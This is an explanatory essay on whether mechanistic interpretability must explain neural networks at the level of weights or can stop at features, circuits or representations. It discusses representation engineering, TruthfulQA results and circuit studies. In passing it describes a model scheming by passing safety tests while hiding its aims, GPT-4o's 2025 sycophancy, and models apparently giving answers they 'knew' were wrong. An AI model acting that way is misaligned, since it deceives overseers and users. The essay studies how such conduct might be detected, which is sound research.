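# Must mechanistic interpretability reach the lowest level of a neural network, or can it stop at an intermediate description?

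## What the levels of a neural network are, and what it means to stop at one

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. An automatic training procedure, not a programmer, sets their values, so the network's makers don't know what it has learned. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the term to the researcher Chris Olah, who introduced it in 2020 to distinguish the study of a network's working parts from methods that only highlighted which pixels of an image had influenced a classifier. An early definition compared the work to reverse engineering a compiled program, which is very hard for people to read, into source code they can follow.

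The comparison with a program leaves open how far down the explanation has to go. A program can be described in machine instructions, in source code or in a manual, and for many purposes the manual is enough. The word "mechanistic" doesn't settle the question either, because the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines the field's task as translating inner computations into algorithms that people can understand, and such algorithms are already more abstract than the network's individual numbers. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation must reach the lowest level or can stop at an intermediate one.

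### From text to activations to output

Most of the debate concerns transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector they receive instead of replacing it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out a rescaling step, layer ℓ computes

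h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_(ℓ−1) stands for the vectors that arrive at the layer and h′_ℓ for the same vectors once attention has made its addition. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token, appends it to the text and starts again.

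The weights, which here include the small constants called biases, are the parameters set during training, and they stay the same for every input. The activations are the temporary values that the network computes from a particular text using those weights.

### The levels from the bottom up

A level of description is a choice of variables for describing a system. A standard example shows how much the choice matters. Given the sequence "ABABA", a language model predicts "B". Researchers have found pairs of attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention module) that account for much of this prediction.

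| Level | Variables | What a description of the "ABABA" case mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and arithmetic | every weight and every operation | all the multiplications and additions between the five tokens and the probability of "B" |
| Neurons | the activation of each single unit | which units are active at the last "A" |
| Features | properties that the network represents | "the token before this one was A", at each "B" |
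| Circuits | connected parts and what passes between them | one head that records which token came before, and a second that uses the record to find "B" |
| Distributed representations | patterns across many units at once | where the vectors for the tokens lie in relation to one another |
| Algorithms | steps of a procedure | find an earlier "A" and copy what followed it |
| Dispositions and personas | stable tendencies across many inputs | a tendency to continue repeated patterns |
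| Input-output behaviour | texts in and texts out | after "ABABA" comes "B" |

The top row is the mechanistic base, the lowest level at issue in this debate. An intermediate description is anything coarser than the base but finer than a record of inputs and outputs.

Neurons once seemed like the natural unit of analysis. A neuron in an MLP takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Early work on image classifiers found neurons that responded to recognisable things such as vertical edges. Later work found that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Changing the activation of one of these neurons alters behaviour connected with each of its concepts.

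Researchers therefore moved from studying neurons to studying features. A feature is a property that a network represents, and researchers usually think of it as a direction in the network's activation space. If a layer's activation vector extends far along the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, the network is representing the text as related to that bridge. A high-dimensional space has room for vastly more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so a layer can hold more features than neurons, though the features interfere with each other somewhat. This is called superposition. How well directions describe what networks represent is still an open question. Barez and colleagues find support for the claim that some concepts correspond to directions, and substantial evidence against the claim that all of them do.

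The word "feature" is also ambiguous, because people use it both for a direction inside the model and for the thing in the world that the direction stands for. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses philosophers' terms to distinguish the two, calling the direction the "vehicle" of the representation and the thing it stands for, such as a bridge, its "content".

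Three tools work mainly at this level. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations or removing one. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It is trained to reproduce the activations through a much wider hidden layer, while a penalty keeps most of the hidden units at or near zero. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic used one to find the bridge feature, along with millions of others, in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that when they steered the model with that feature, it described its own physical form as the Golden Gate Bridge.

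A description in features can thus have more variables than a description in neurons. It still counts as coarser because only a few of them matter for any one input, and because the reconstruction discards whatever the dictionary fails to capture. The dictionary is also not unique, because different decompositions can fit the same activity, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*.

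A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. The parts may be attention heads and MLPs, or they may be features. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a skill across a whole dataset, while others trace how features lead to one answer to one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Finding a circuit doesn't by itself reveal the algorithm it carries out, because researchers can know which heads matter before they know what those heads do. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats finding the circuit and stating its algorithm as separate phases of the work.

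Higher-level descriptions can omit the network's parts and refer instead to dispositions, such as a readiness to refuse certain requests, or to personas, the characters a model can adopt. Research often connects distant levels. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), for example, Isaac Kauvar uses circuits to study how a persona modifies a response.

The eight rows do not form a strict hierarchy. A circuit can have features as its parts, and a distributed representation can be a cluster of many feature directions. For example, inputs about cats lie near one another because they score highly on features such as furriness and pointed ears. One could define further levels in between.

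### Why the lowest level is the weights

Below the weights are the chip and its electrons, but the debate stops at the weights because the same chip can run any number of models. If an engineer copies the weights to a different chip, the model behaves as before, apart from small rounding differences. Whatever distinguishes an honest model from a deceptive one of the same design therefore lies in the weights. So even researchers who want to reach the lowest level accept one abstraction, which is to ignore the chip's voltages, and nobody thinks they lose anything by it.

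Many authors discuss these questions in terms of three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in 1982. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers in some notation, perhaps decimal, and adds the least significant digits first, carrying where necessary. At the implementation level, it is a set of gears or a silicon circuit.

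The eight levels above do not correspond to Marr's levels, because they classify variables and his classify questions: what a system computes and why, by what procedure, and in what material. Marr's implementation level includes both the weights and the chip. His computational level includes the goal of a computation and the reason the computation suits the task, neither of which appears in a record of inputs and outputs. The levels in dispute, from neurons to distributed representations, fall near the border between algorithm and implementation, and authors place them on different sides of it. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) assigns mechanistic interpretability to the implementation level. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) treats the implementation as what researchers already know, and algorithmic and computational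 explanations as the ones worth seeking. Asking for "an algorithmic explanation" therefore does not specify how low a level the explanation must reach.

### How the levels depend on one another

Four terms describe the relations between levels, and a network small enough to work through by hand can illustrate them. It takes a number x, passes it to two neurons and returns

y = a₁ · max(0, w₁x) + a₂ · max(0, w₂x)

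Each neuron multiplies x by its weight w and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network multiplies the two outputs by the weights a₁ and a₂ respectively, then adds them. Here are three settings of the weights.

| Network | w₁ | w₂ | a₁ | a₂ | Activations at x = 3 | y at x = 3 | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3 and 0 | 3 | absolute value of x |
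| B | 2 | −4 | ½ | ¼ | 6 and 0 | 3 | absolute value of x |
| C | 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 6 and 0 | 6 | twice the absolute value |

Higher-level facts supervene on lower-level facts when the higher-level facts cannot differ unless the lower-level facts differ. The function a network computes supervenes on its weights, so at least one weight must differ between A and C, because they compute different functions. But networks with different weights can compute the same function, as A and B do. They differ in every weight and give the same output for every input.

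That failure is multiple realisability, the possibility that many different lower-level states produce the same higher-level state. In this network, infinitely many settings yield the absolute value, because any setting works if w₁ is positive, w₂ is negative, a₁w₁ = 1 and a₂w₂ = −1. Something similar happens in real models. Hu and colleagues cite findings that a circuit's algorithm stays fairly constant over training and across model sizes while the components that carry it out change.

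Coarse-graining is a rule that groups many lower-level states into one higher-level state. One such rule groups states that have the same function, so it puts A and B together. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) observe in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a paper on consciousness, that coarse-graining automatically produces multiple realisability, because many lower-level states can realise the same higher-level state.

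Multiple realisability therefore cannot show by itself that a higher level is worth having. We could also group networks by the sum of their weights. That would put A with C, since both sums equal 2, and separate A from B, but it wouldn't help us predict what any of them will do. A higher level is worth having if it has closure, meaning that its own states are enough to predict or control what happens next at that level. The table also shows that activations alone don't determine a network's output. At x = 3, B and C have identical activations but give different outputs because the weights that come afterwards differ.

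Emergence is the loosest of the four terms. It refers to properties of a whole that its parts lack, or that are hard to discover by studying the parts. In network A, the two neurons together compute the absolute value, which neither computes alone. He and colleagues give the example of flocking, where nobody could discover the rules, such as steering towards the average heading of neighbours, by studying one bird. Other writers use the word only for properties that appear when a system is large enough. Both uses are compatible with supervenience.

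Bennett (2025) notes in *Supervenience* that a supervenience claim states a constraint between two sets of facts without explaining why the constraint holds. Bennett also warns that the base can be wider than it looks. For example, whether a piece of paper is a real dollar bill depends on who printed it and where, as well as on the ink. The same may be true of features. The direction for the Golden Gate Bridge depends on weights and activations, but whether it represents that particular bridge plausibly also depends on the model's training and on the world. If so, a complete account of the weights would still leave out part of what people mean when they say what a model represents.

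### Full access without understanding

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers have complete access to the neural networks they study but still do not understand them. Researchers have every weight, and they can compute the network's output for any input, repeat any experiment exactly and change any internal value to arbitrary precision. A physicist with the same access could see and move every particle. Most scientists start from observations and look for a formal description, while interpretability researchers start with the complete formal description and have to use experiments to make sense of it.

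They lack a particular kind of compression, according to Ayonrinde and Jaburi. This is a statement much shorter than the network that shows the regularities behind its behaviour and lets a person predict new cases. Being short is not enough, since a zip file is also short but doesn't explain anything.

"Understand" can refer to three goals here, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. The first is to predict what a model will do. Anyone with the weights can do this perfectly for a given prompt by running the model, but nobody can run it on every prompt it will ever receive, so useful predictions have to cover cases not yet tried. The second goal is to control the model, for example by making it honest or removing a dangerous skill. The third is to know how it produces its behaviour.

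Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. A probe may read from the activations a property that the model never uses, which can allow prediction without control. Researchers can push a model towards or away from refusing requests using a single direction, but Barez and colleagues caution that this does not mean the direction is all there is to how the model represents refusal. The researchers then have control without full understanding. Barez and colleagues add that a mechanistic explanation does not guarantee reliable control. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes similar distinctions in a scale of claims about features. One claim is that a decoder can recover a feature's value, another is that intervening on the feature changes behaviour, and the most demanding is that the account predicts what would happen in situations it was not fitted to.

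The question is whether an intermediate description is enough to predict, control or understand a model as people want to, or whether only the lowest-level mechanisms are. Some would stop at a higher level, as AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends. They hold that representations spread across many neurons are often enough to understand or predict a model and to make it safer. Others would go lower. The essay *an ambitious vision for interpretability* aims at a full understanding of how networks work, through circuits that are simple enough to follow and rigorously faithful to the model. Williams and colleagues hold that no level is privileged and that the purpose of the inquiry decides which one matters most.

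## The case for stopping at a higher level

Researchers who would stop at an intermediate description agree that a network's behaviour comes from its weights, but deny that it must be explained in terms of them. Scientists and philosophers had a similar argument in the 1970s about physics, which covers every physical event but has not made chemistry, psychology or economics redundant.

### Why physics did not replace the other sciences

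P. W. Anderson, a physicist who studied solids and other large collections of particles, opposed the idea that only the search for basic laws counts as fundamental research in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that the same basic laws govern all ordinary matter, including minds and bodies. But he rejected the "constructionist" hypothesis that someone who knows the laws can work out from them how large systems will behave.

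Ammonia is his simplest example. Chemists describe the molecule as a pyramid, with three hydrogen atoms at the base and a negatively charged nitrogen atom at the tip. In quantum mechanics, a state that stays the same over time must be as symmetrical as the laws that govern it, and the pyramid is lopsided, so it can't be such a state. The nitrogen atom passes back and forth through the triangle of hydrogens about 30 billion times a second, and the only unchanging state is an equal mixture of the pyramid and its inverse. Heavier molecules invert less often. Hydrogen phosphide inverts at a tenth of ammonia's rate, and a sugar molecule from a living organism, with about 40 atoms, never does. The same basic laws govern all three molecules, but for sugar a chemist has to set the symmetry aside and treat the direction of the molecule's twist as a fixed fact.

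Anderson also points to superconductivity, the ability of some materials to carry current without resistance. Physicists had every basic law they needed 30 years before anyone explained it. Interpretability researchers are in a similar position, since they have all of a network's weights but still lack an explanation of how it works.

He expected building upwards from the parts to be nearly impossible, but thought that analysing a known phenomenon into its parts could be very fruitful, as when biologists traced genetics to biochemistry. His argument therefore supports starting at a higher level more strongly than it supports staying there.

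Anderson's obstacle is mostly one of difficulty, so a clever enough physicist might overcome it. *Special Sciences* (1974), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, gives a reason for stopping at a higher level that would remain even then. Fodor asks what it would take to reduce a law of economics to physics. Suppose the economic law is S₁ → S₂, meaning that situations of kind S₁ bring about situations of kind S₂. A strict reduction needs two "bridge laws", S₁ ↔ P₁ and S₂ ↔ P₂, which match each economic kind with a physical kind, and a physical law, P₁ → P₂.

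Fodor's example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. The law applies to monetary exchanges, which are all physical events, but people have made them with strings of shell beads, dollar bills and signed cheques. A physical description that covered them all would be an enormous list of unlike things joined by "or", and Fodor doubts that physics has any laws about such a list. He suggests that it is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat, but not a law that sunlight-or-friction produces carbohydrates-or-heat. Economists could avoid the problem by treating each physical form of money as a separate kind, but then they could make no general statements about money.

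Fodor can hold that every event is physical, a view he calls token physicalism, and still deny that economics or psychology reduces to physics. He thinks we have these sciences "because of the way the world is put together", and would need them even if we could see every particle. Refusals in language models may be like monetary exchanges, which can take many physical forms. If thousands of different weight settings all produce a model that refuses dangerous requests, a general statement about refusal has to leave out the particular weights.

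Fodor accepts a cost. The laws of the higher-level sciences have exceptions, and he expects scientists to explain those exceptions one level down.

### Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott applied this way of thinking to interpretability in their May 2025 AI Frontiers article. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, had helped develop the method the article recommends.

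Hendrycks and Hiscott claim that modern networks are complex systems, which have huge numbers of parts with many weak, nonlinear connections between them. Such systems have properties that a smaller collection of the same parts would lack. Scientists who study complex systems such as the weather, living things or human behaviour usually start from large-scale patterns, and Hendrycks and Hiscott want AI researchers to do the same. They don't expect networks to become simpler, because they think complexity is part of what makes networks powerful.

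Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that every decision has a mechanism a person could understand. Drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many small influences affected the choice. A network may reach an answer in the same way, and they say the assumption that specific, understandable processes lie behind it is "just that: an assumption". They add that an explanation short enough to understand would leave out unusual cases. That worry applies to any short description, including the kind they favour.

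The strongest evidence from networks themselves for stopping at a higher level is that models often behave much the same overall after researchers remove entire layers. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) used this point and traced it to a 2016 experiment by Andreas Veit and colleagues on ResNets, image networks in which each layer adds to a running sum. Transformers have the same design, and later studies found similar robustness in language models. The design helps explain the result, because deleting a layer removes only its contribution to the running sum, called the residual stream in transformers, and leaves the others in place, though later layers then compute theirs from a slightly different input. Zou and colleagues conclude that layers gradually refine a shared representation, and that the findings are incompatible with a purely circuit-based account.

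That conclusion is probably too strong. If a circuit runs through three layers of a large model, deleting one of those layers should damage the skill the circuit supports but leave most other skills intact, and deleting a different layer should do the circuit little harm. A measure of overall behaviour averages over all the model's skills, so it can miss damage to one of them. The experiments do count against the idea that removing any part of a network stops the whole network from working.

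The last part of the case is the record of the research so far, which Hendrycks and Hiscott regard as very poor:

- Researchers produced images of what individual neurons in image classifiers respond to, but many neurons are polysemantic, and typical images are hard to interpret.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values.
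- In 2021 researchers found that the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to share a theme. With a different dataset, the theme disappeared.
- In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months locating the components that a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, used for one task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
- In March 2025 DeepMind gave lower priority to its work on sparse autoencoders after disappointing results.

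Only some of this evidence counts against low-level explanation. Olah chose the word "mechanistic" partly to distinguish his work from saliency maps, so their failure is hardly evidence against the mechanistic programme. The BERT and Chinchilla results are more damaging, because in both, researchers found what looked like a component's function and then saw the pattern weaken under a modest change.

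*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives a more favourable account of the field's record. Christopher Potts, who works on language models at Stanford University, points out that the discovery of induction heads, the attention heads that continue patterns such as "ABABA", led to better designs for a rival type of network. He also thinks the complexity of neural networks is no reason to despair, because people built them, they are closed and deterministic, and biologists study much less convenient systems without giving up.

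Potts concedes, however, that he has no success story to offer on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the model's later training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part, and nothing in Potts's account suggests that a representation-level method did either. The episode supports testing what models do, a level higher than the one Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

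They choose a level using advice from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, which they word as "Operate at the level of most invariances", along with an instruction to look there for rules that generalise. An invariance is something that stays the same while other things change. For instance, networks with different weights can all compute the absolute value of a number, so "computes the absolute value" is more invariant than any one weight. The advice doesn't always favour the highest level. If a circuit's algorithm stays the same while its components change, as Hu and colleagues report, the advice would have researchers study the algorithm, which mechanistic interpretability already looks for.

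Hendrycks and Hiscott favor working at the level of distributed representations. They propose that developers set safety objectives, then measure and adjust a model's compliance directly at that level. They would let some low-level research continue, but with fewer resources and on the assumption that it will not succeed.

### Representation engineering step by step

The method they mean is representation engineering. Zou and colleagues took its main idea from a division in neuroscience between researchers who explain thought by connections between neurons and those who explain it by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. The basic procedure has five steps, and honesty can serve as an example.

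1. **Write contrasting prompts.** The researchers take a set of statements and instruct the model to be honest in one version of the prompt and dishonest in the other. For a concept such as truthfulness, as opposed to a way of behaving, they show the model different statements and ask it to consider how truthful each one is.
2. **Collect activations.** They run the prompts and save the vectors that a layer computes. For a concept they usually take the vector at the last token, and for a way of behaving they take one at every token of the response.
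3. **Extract a direction.** They subtract the vectors in pairs, so that whatever the two prompts share should largely cancel out. A standard statistical technique called principal component analysis then finds the direction along which the differences vary most. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough.
4. **Read it.** For a new text, they multiply the activation vector by the direction, entry by entry, and add up the results. A high total suggests that the model is representing the text as honest.
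5. **Add or suppress it.** They add the direction to the activations to strengthen the property, subtract it to push the other way, or remove whatever part of the activations lies along it.

Suppose that a layer had only two dimensions, that its activation vector was h = (3, 4) and that the direction for honesty was v = (1, 0). The reading would be 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. Adding the direction would give (4, 4) and subtracting it would give (2, 4). To remove it, the researchers would compute

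h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v = (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4)

which leaves everything except the honesty component as it was.

Using the honesty direction, Zou and colleagues could tell, with over 90% accuracy on held-out examples, whether a model had been told to be honest or dishonest. They could also use it to change what the model said. Asked for the highest mountain in the world, one model correctly named Mount Everest, but after the researchers subtracted the direction, it said the mountain was in the United States. They did this without finding out which heads or neurons compute honesty, or how.

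A direction that is good for reading a property may be useless for controlling it. Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction for the pleasantness of situations. Logistic regression, a common way to train a probe, gave the most accurate readings, but strengthening or suppressing the direction it found hardly affected the output. They therefore recommend testing whether a direction predicts the property, whether adding it changes behaviour, whether removing it harms performance, and whether putting it back restores performance.

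The method also relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that high-level concepts correspond to directions or something close to them. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) trace the method's success to this hypothesis in their survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*. Like Barez and colleagues, they find much better evidence that some concepts correspond to directions than that all of them do. They also warn that, because of superposition, changing one feature may disturb others. If a dangerous tendency had no direction of its own, a researcher following the five steps would still get a vector, and would need the further tests to discover that it was the wrong one.

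### What the method achieved on TruthfulQA

The best-known numbers from 2023 come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Zou and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-Chat, an older family of models from Meta, on a multiple-choice version. They compared three ways to get an answer. The standard way takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. The second asks the model to rate in words how truthful each option is. Both are zero-shot, meaning that the prompt includes no example questions. The third picks an option by reading a truthfulness direction in the model's activations, ignoring its output. They extracted that direction from three different sets of examples.

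| Model size (parameters) | Zero-shot, most probable option | Zero-shot, rating in words | Reading the direction (three example sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0%, 58.9%, 58.2% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6%, 53.1%, 54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9%, 69.8%, 69.8% |

Reading the direction beat the standard method by a wide margin at every model size. Its advantage over asking the model to rate the options was much less consistent. It was more than 20 points for the smallest model and 7 to 11 points for the largest. For the middle model, it was small and, with one set of examples, slightly negative. The researchers used a few labelled questions to choose the layer and to decide which end of the direction meant "true", but not to find the direction.

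The results suggest that the models' activations held information about truth that their standard answers did not reflect. Zou and colleagues infer that the models often knew the right answer and dishonestly gave another, but the results alone don't show dishonesty. The standard method selects the answer that is the most probable text, and a popular misconception may be probable simply because many people have written it.

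They then tried to improve the models' answers. Adding a fixed honesty direction raised the standard score only from 31.0% to 34.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 35.9% to 42.4% for the 13-billion one. Computing a new vector for each question, from the difference between the activations under a truthful instruction and an untruthful one, worked better. It gave 47.9% and 54.0%, the best results on the test at the time, but took more than three times as much computation. They also trained a small set of extra weights to imitate the effect, which gave 42.3% and 47.5% and added almost no computation when the model ran.

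This result supports the higher-level view. With a few dozen examples and some vector arithmetic, the researchers could read and influence something as abstract as truthfulness in models whose circuits nobody had worked out. The result is weaker evidence that low-level knowledge would have added nothing, because they had no circuit-based method to compare with theirs.

### Mechanisms, representations and the charge of reductionism

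In an appendix, Zou and colleagues explain why they prefer representations to mechanisms. They grant that one could in principle derive a network's representations from its neurons, just as one could understand a program from its machine-level code. But they doubt that this would be useful, and think it might hide important patterns. Echoing Anderson, they write that representation engineering is not applied mechanistic interpretability, "just as biology is not applied chemistry".

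They separately argue that changing a low-level mechanism in a complex system often has diffuse and unexpected effects on the rest. The essay *complex systems are hard to control* makes the point more broadly, classing neural networks with ecosystems, financial markets and other systems in which straightforward attempts at control lead to unintended consequences. That warning would also cover adding a vector to a model's activations, so it does not apply only to low-level changes.

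The appendix ends by conceding that researchers can build "staircases" between the bottom level and the top, and that the field should therefore pursue both mechanistic interpretability and representation reading. Zou and colleagues take the staircase image from a book by Gell-Mann, which Hendrycks and Hiscott later quoted in their 2025 article. That article is less favorable to mechanistic interpretability. The two papers differ mainly on where effort should go, and this difference depends more on the research record than on the theory of complex systems.

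Hendrycks and Hiscott also call the mechanistic approach "reductionist", a charge that Williams and colleagues say practitioners can safely dismiss. In the philosophical sense, a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised to produce something, and it can exist at any scale. A firing neuron is one part of a mechanism in the brain, and the ion channels that make it fire form another mechanism inside it. Neither mechanism is more mechanistic than the other, and someone who studies the smaller one need not consider it more real.

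The reply is correct about most current work. "Reductionist" would fit someone who insisted on explaining a network weight by weight, but researchers who study features and circuits already work above that level. The features they look for are usually directions in activation space, like Zou and colleagues' honesty vector. The two sides still disagree about how much more to explain. A circuit researcher who finds a direction for honesty goes on to ask which earlier features produce it and which later ones use it, while Hendrycks and Hiscott think developers can often make a model safer without knowing the answer.

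### The argument from supervenience

Anderson, Fodor and the advocates of representation engineering share an argument, though none of them states it in full for neural networks. The numbered premises below set it out.

1. The weights fix the higher-level facts, so two models cannot differ in their features or dispositions unless their weights differ.
2. Many different settings of the weights produce the same features or dispositions.
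3. The differences among those settings make no difference to the behaviour that people want to predict or control.
4. Therefore people can predict and control that behaviour from the features or dispositions, and can leave the weights out.

The argument depends mainly on its third premise, that the higher level is closed. The first two premises hold even for useless groupings, such as grouping networks by the sum of their weights. Researchers have to establish closure separately for each higher-level description and each kind of behaviour.

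The argument for stopping at a higher level needs the premise that different low-level states have the same effects when they realise the same higher-level state. In the older examples, experience supplies this premise. Gresham's law, if true, holds whether people pay with shell beads or banknotes. Fodor explicitly says that the argument needs a premise of this kind. He supposes, for illustration, that psychologists classify mental states by their effects on behaviour. All the brain states that can realise one mental state must then have the same effects on behaviour, and he adds that neurology might explain why they do. Similarly, researchers might need to study a network's weights to learn when they can ignore them. They could also test whether models that share a representation behave alike, but this would establish the premise only for the situations they tried.

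Networks A and B, the small networks that both compute the absolute value of x, show that the premise can hold for one purpose and fail for another. Predicting their outputs doesn't require knowing which network is which. The difference matters when someone steers them at x = 3 by adding 1 to the first neuron's activation. In A, that activation goes from 3 to 4, and the output becomes 4. In B, which halves the first neuron's activation before adding it to the output, the activation goes from 6 to 7, and the output becomes 3.5. Doubling the activation instead makes both networks return 6.

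A defender of the higher-level description can respond by adding each network's sensitivity to steering. The premise would then hold for this kind of intervention, and one can measure the sensitivity without reading the weights. In A and B, though, the sensitivity is the weight that follows the first neuron, which is 1 in one network and ½ in the other.

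## The case for going down to the mechanism

Anyone who had read the weights of networks A and B would have known in advance that they respond differently to steering. Researchers who want to explain large models at the lowest level similarly hope to predict how a model will behave in situations nobody has tried. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended that aim in a December 2025 essay, after some of the field had turned to more modest goals with quicker practical benefits.

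### What behaviour can't reveal

Gao's first reason is that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A model that passes every safety test may be safe, or it may be scheming, which means hiding its own aims until it can act on them. If it hides them well, more tests of the same kind won't show which it is. Gao compares this to debugging. A programmer can try to guess what is wrong with a program by adding print statements, which display a value or two at chosen points. Each run gives only a little information, and the resulting picture can mislead. A debugger, which can pause the program and display its internal state, often exposes several false assumptions at once.

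Gao's other reason is that methods nobody understands can stop working without warning. Future systems will probably differ a lot from today's models, and a technique that keeps today's models safe may fail on them. He compares relying on methods nobody understands to fixing software by changing settings until the bug disappears. Someone who knows why a technique works can better predict which changes would break it.

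The comparison with a debugger explains why it helps to look inside a model, but not how far down to look. Hendrycks and Hiscott also look inside. If a direction in activation space reliably separated honest models from scheming ones, they could tell the two apart in Gao's example without tracing any circuits. Justifying a lower level of analysis therefore requires a reason to distrust what researchers find at the level of representations.

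### The lowest level as a foundation

Chris Olah argues in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) that researchers can easily mistake what a layer represents. Image classifiers often develop a detector for dog heads, and the layer just before it already has separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe trained on that earlier layer can combine them to predict dog heads very accurately, so a researcher might report a dog-head feature in a layer that has only detectors for the parts. A large network does so much computation that some of it will correlate with almost any plausible hypothesis, so a researcher can find support for a wrong one. If a circuit is small enough, however, a claim about what it does becomes a mathematical question that researchers can answer from the weights.

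Someone who only wants to predict whether a picture contains a dog can ignore the mistake, but it matters for finding out where the network combines the evidence or what deleting a component would do.

Olah does not want researchers to keep working at the lowest level. Mathematicians can reduce a theorem to axioms and programmers can reduce a program to machine instructions, but they rarely work at that level. They use it to check higher-level claims and to translate between abstractions. Olah compares studying circuits to studying tiny veins, and hopes researchers will eventually find a network's equivalent of the heart.

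Olah has some evidence that larger structures exist. Features in image models often come in families whose members differ in one variable, such as orientation, and the circuits that compute them vary in the same way. In language models, some neurons seem to respond to a particular token in a particular language, which would be a family with two variables. If most features belong to families, people could understand millions of them by learning how they are organised. Induction heads also show that a small mechanism can explain a large-scale pattern, because their formation during training can produce a visible bump in the curve of the model's error. Most of this evidence comes from image models, though, and Olah thinks superposition hides similar structure in language models.

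### The 2022 circuit that later work tries to beat

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", the indirect object of the sentence. A simple rule gives the right answer: find the names, discard any that appear twice and output the one that is left.

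To find the heads responsible, the researchers ran a sentence through the model but replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell sharply, the head mattered. They started with the heads that directly affect the model's output and worked backwards, finding 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect the repeated name. Others use that information to make later "name mover" heads attend less to "John", and these then copy the remaining name to the output.

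Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of every other head with its average. The circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model to check whether the two still behaved alike. The circuit and the model did behave alike when the heads were chosen at random, but when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets to remove, they found some for which the difference was as large as 87% of the model's original preference. So the circuit was missing something important. It also left out the MLPs, although the model couldn't do the task without the ones after the first layer.

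Even this incomplete account let the researchers predict when the model would fail. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. The researchers added a sentence with a second "Mary", and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from under 1%. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

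### Training models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to get simpler circuits by training models whose weights are mostly zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights available and gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They also set all but about a quarter of the activations to zero at various points in the network.

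The researchers trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. To isolate the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on-off switch. A node is about as small as a unit can be, such as one neuron or one channel (a single entry in the vectors that an attention head uses). They then trained the switches to keep the task error low with as few nodes on as possible. The nodes left on are the circuit. A node that is switched off is fixed at its average activation over the training text, not at zero. This is called mean ablation, and it removes the node's information about the particular input. As a further check, the researchers removed only the circuit from the full model, and performance on the task collapsed.

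One of the tasks is to close a string of text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

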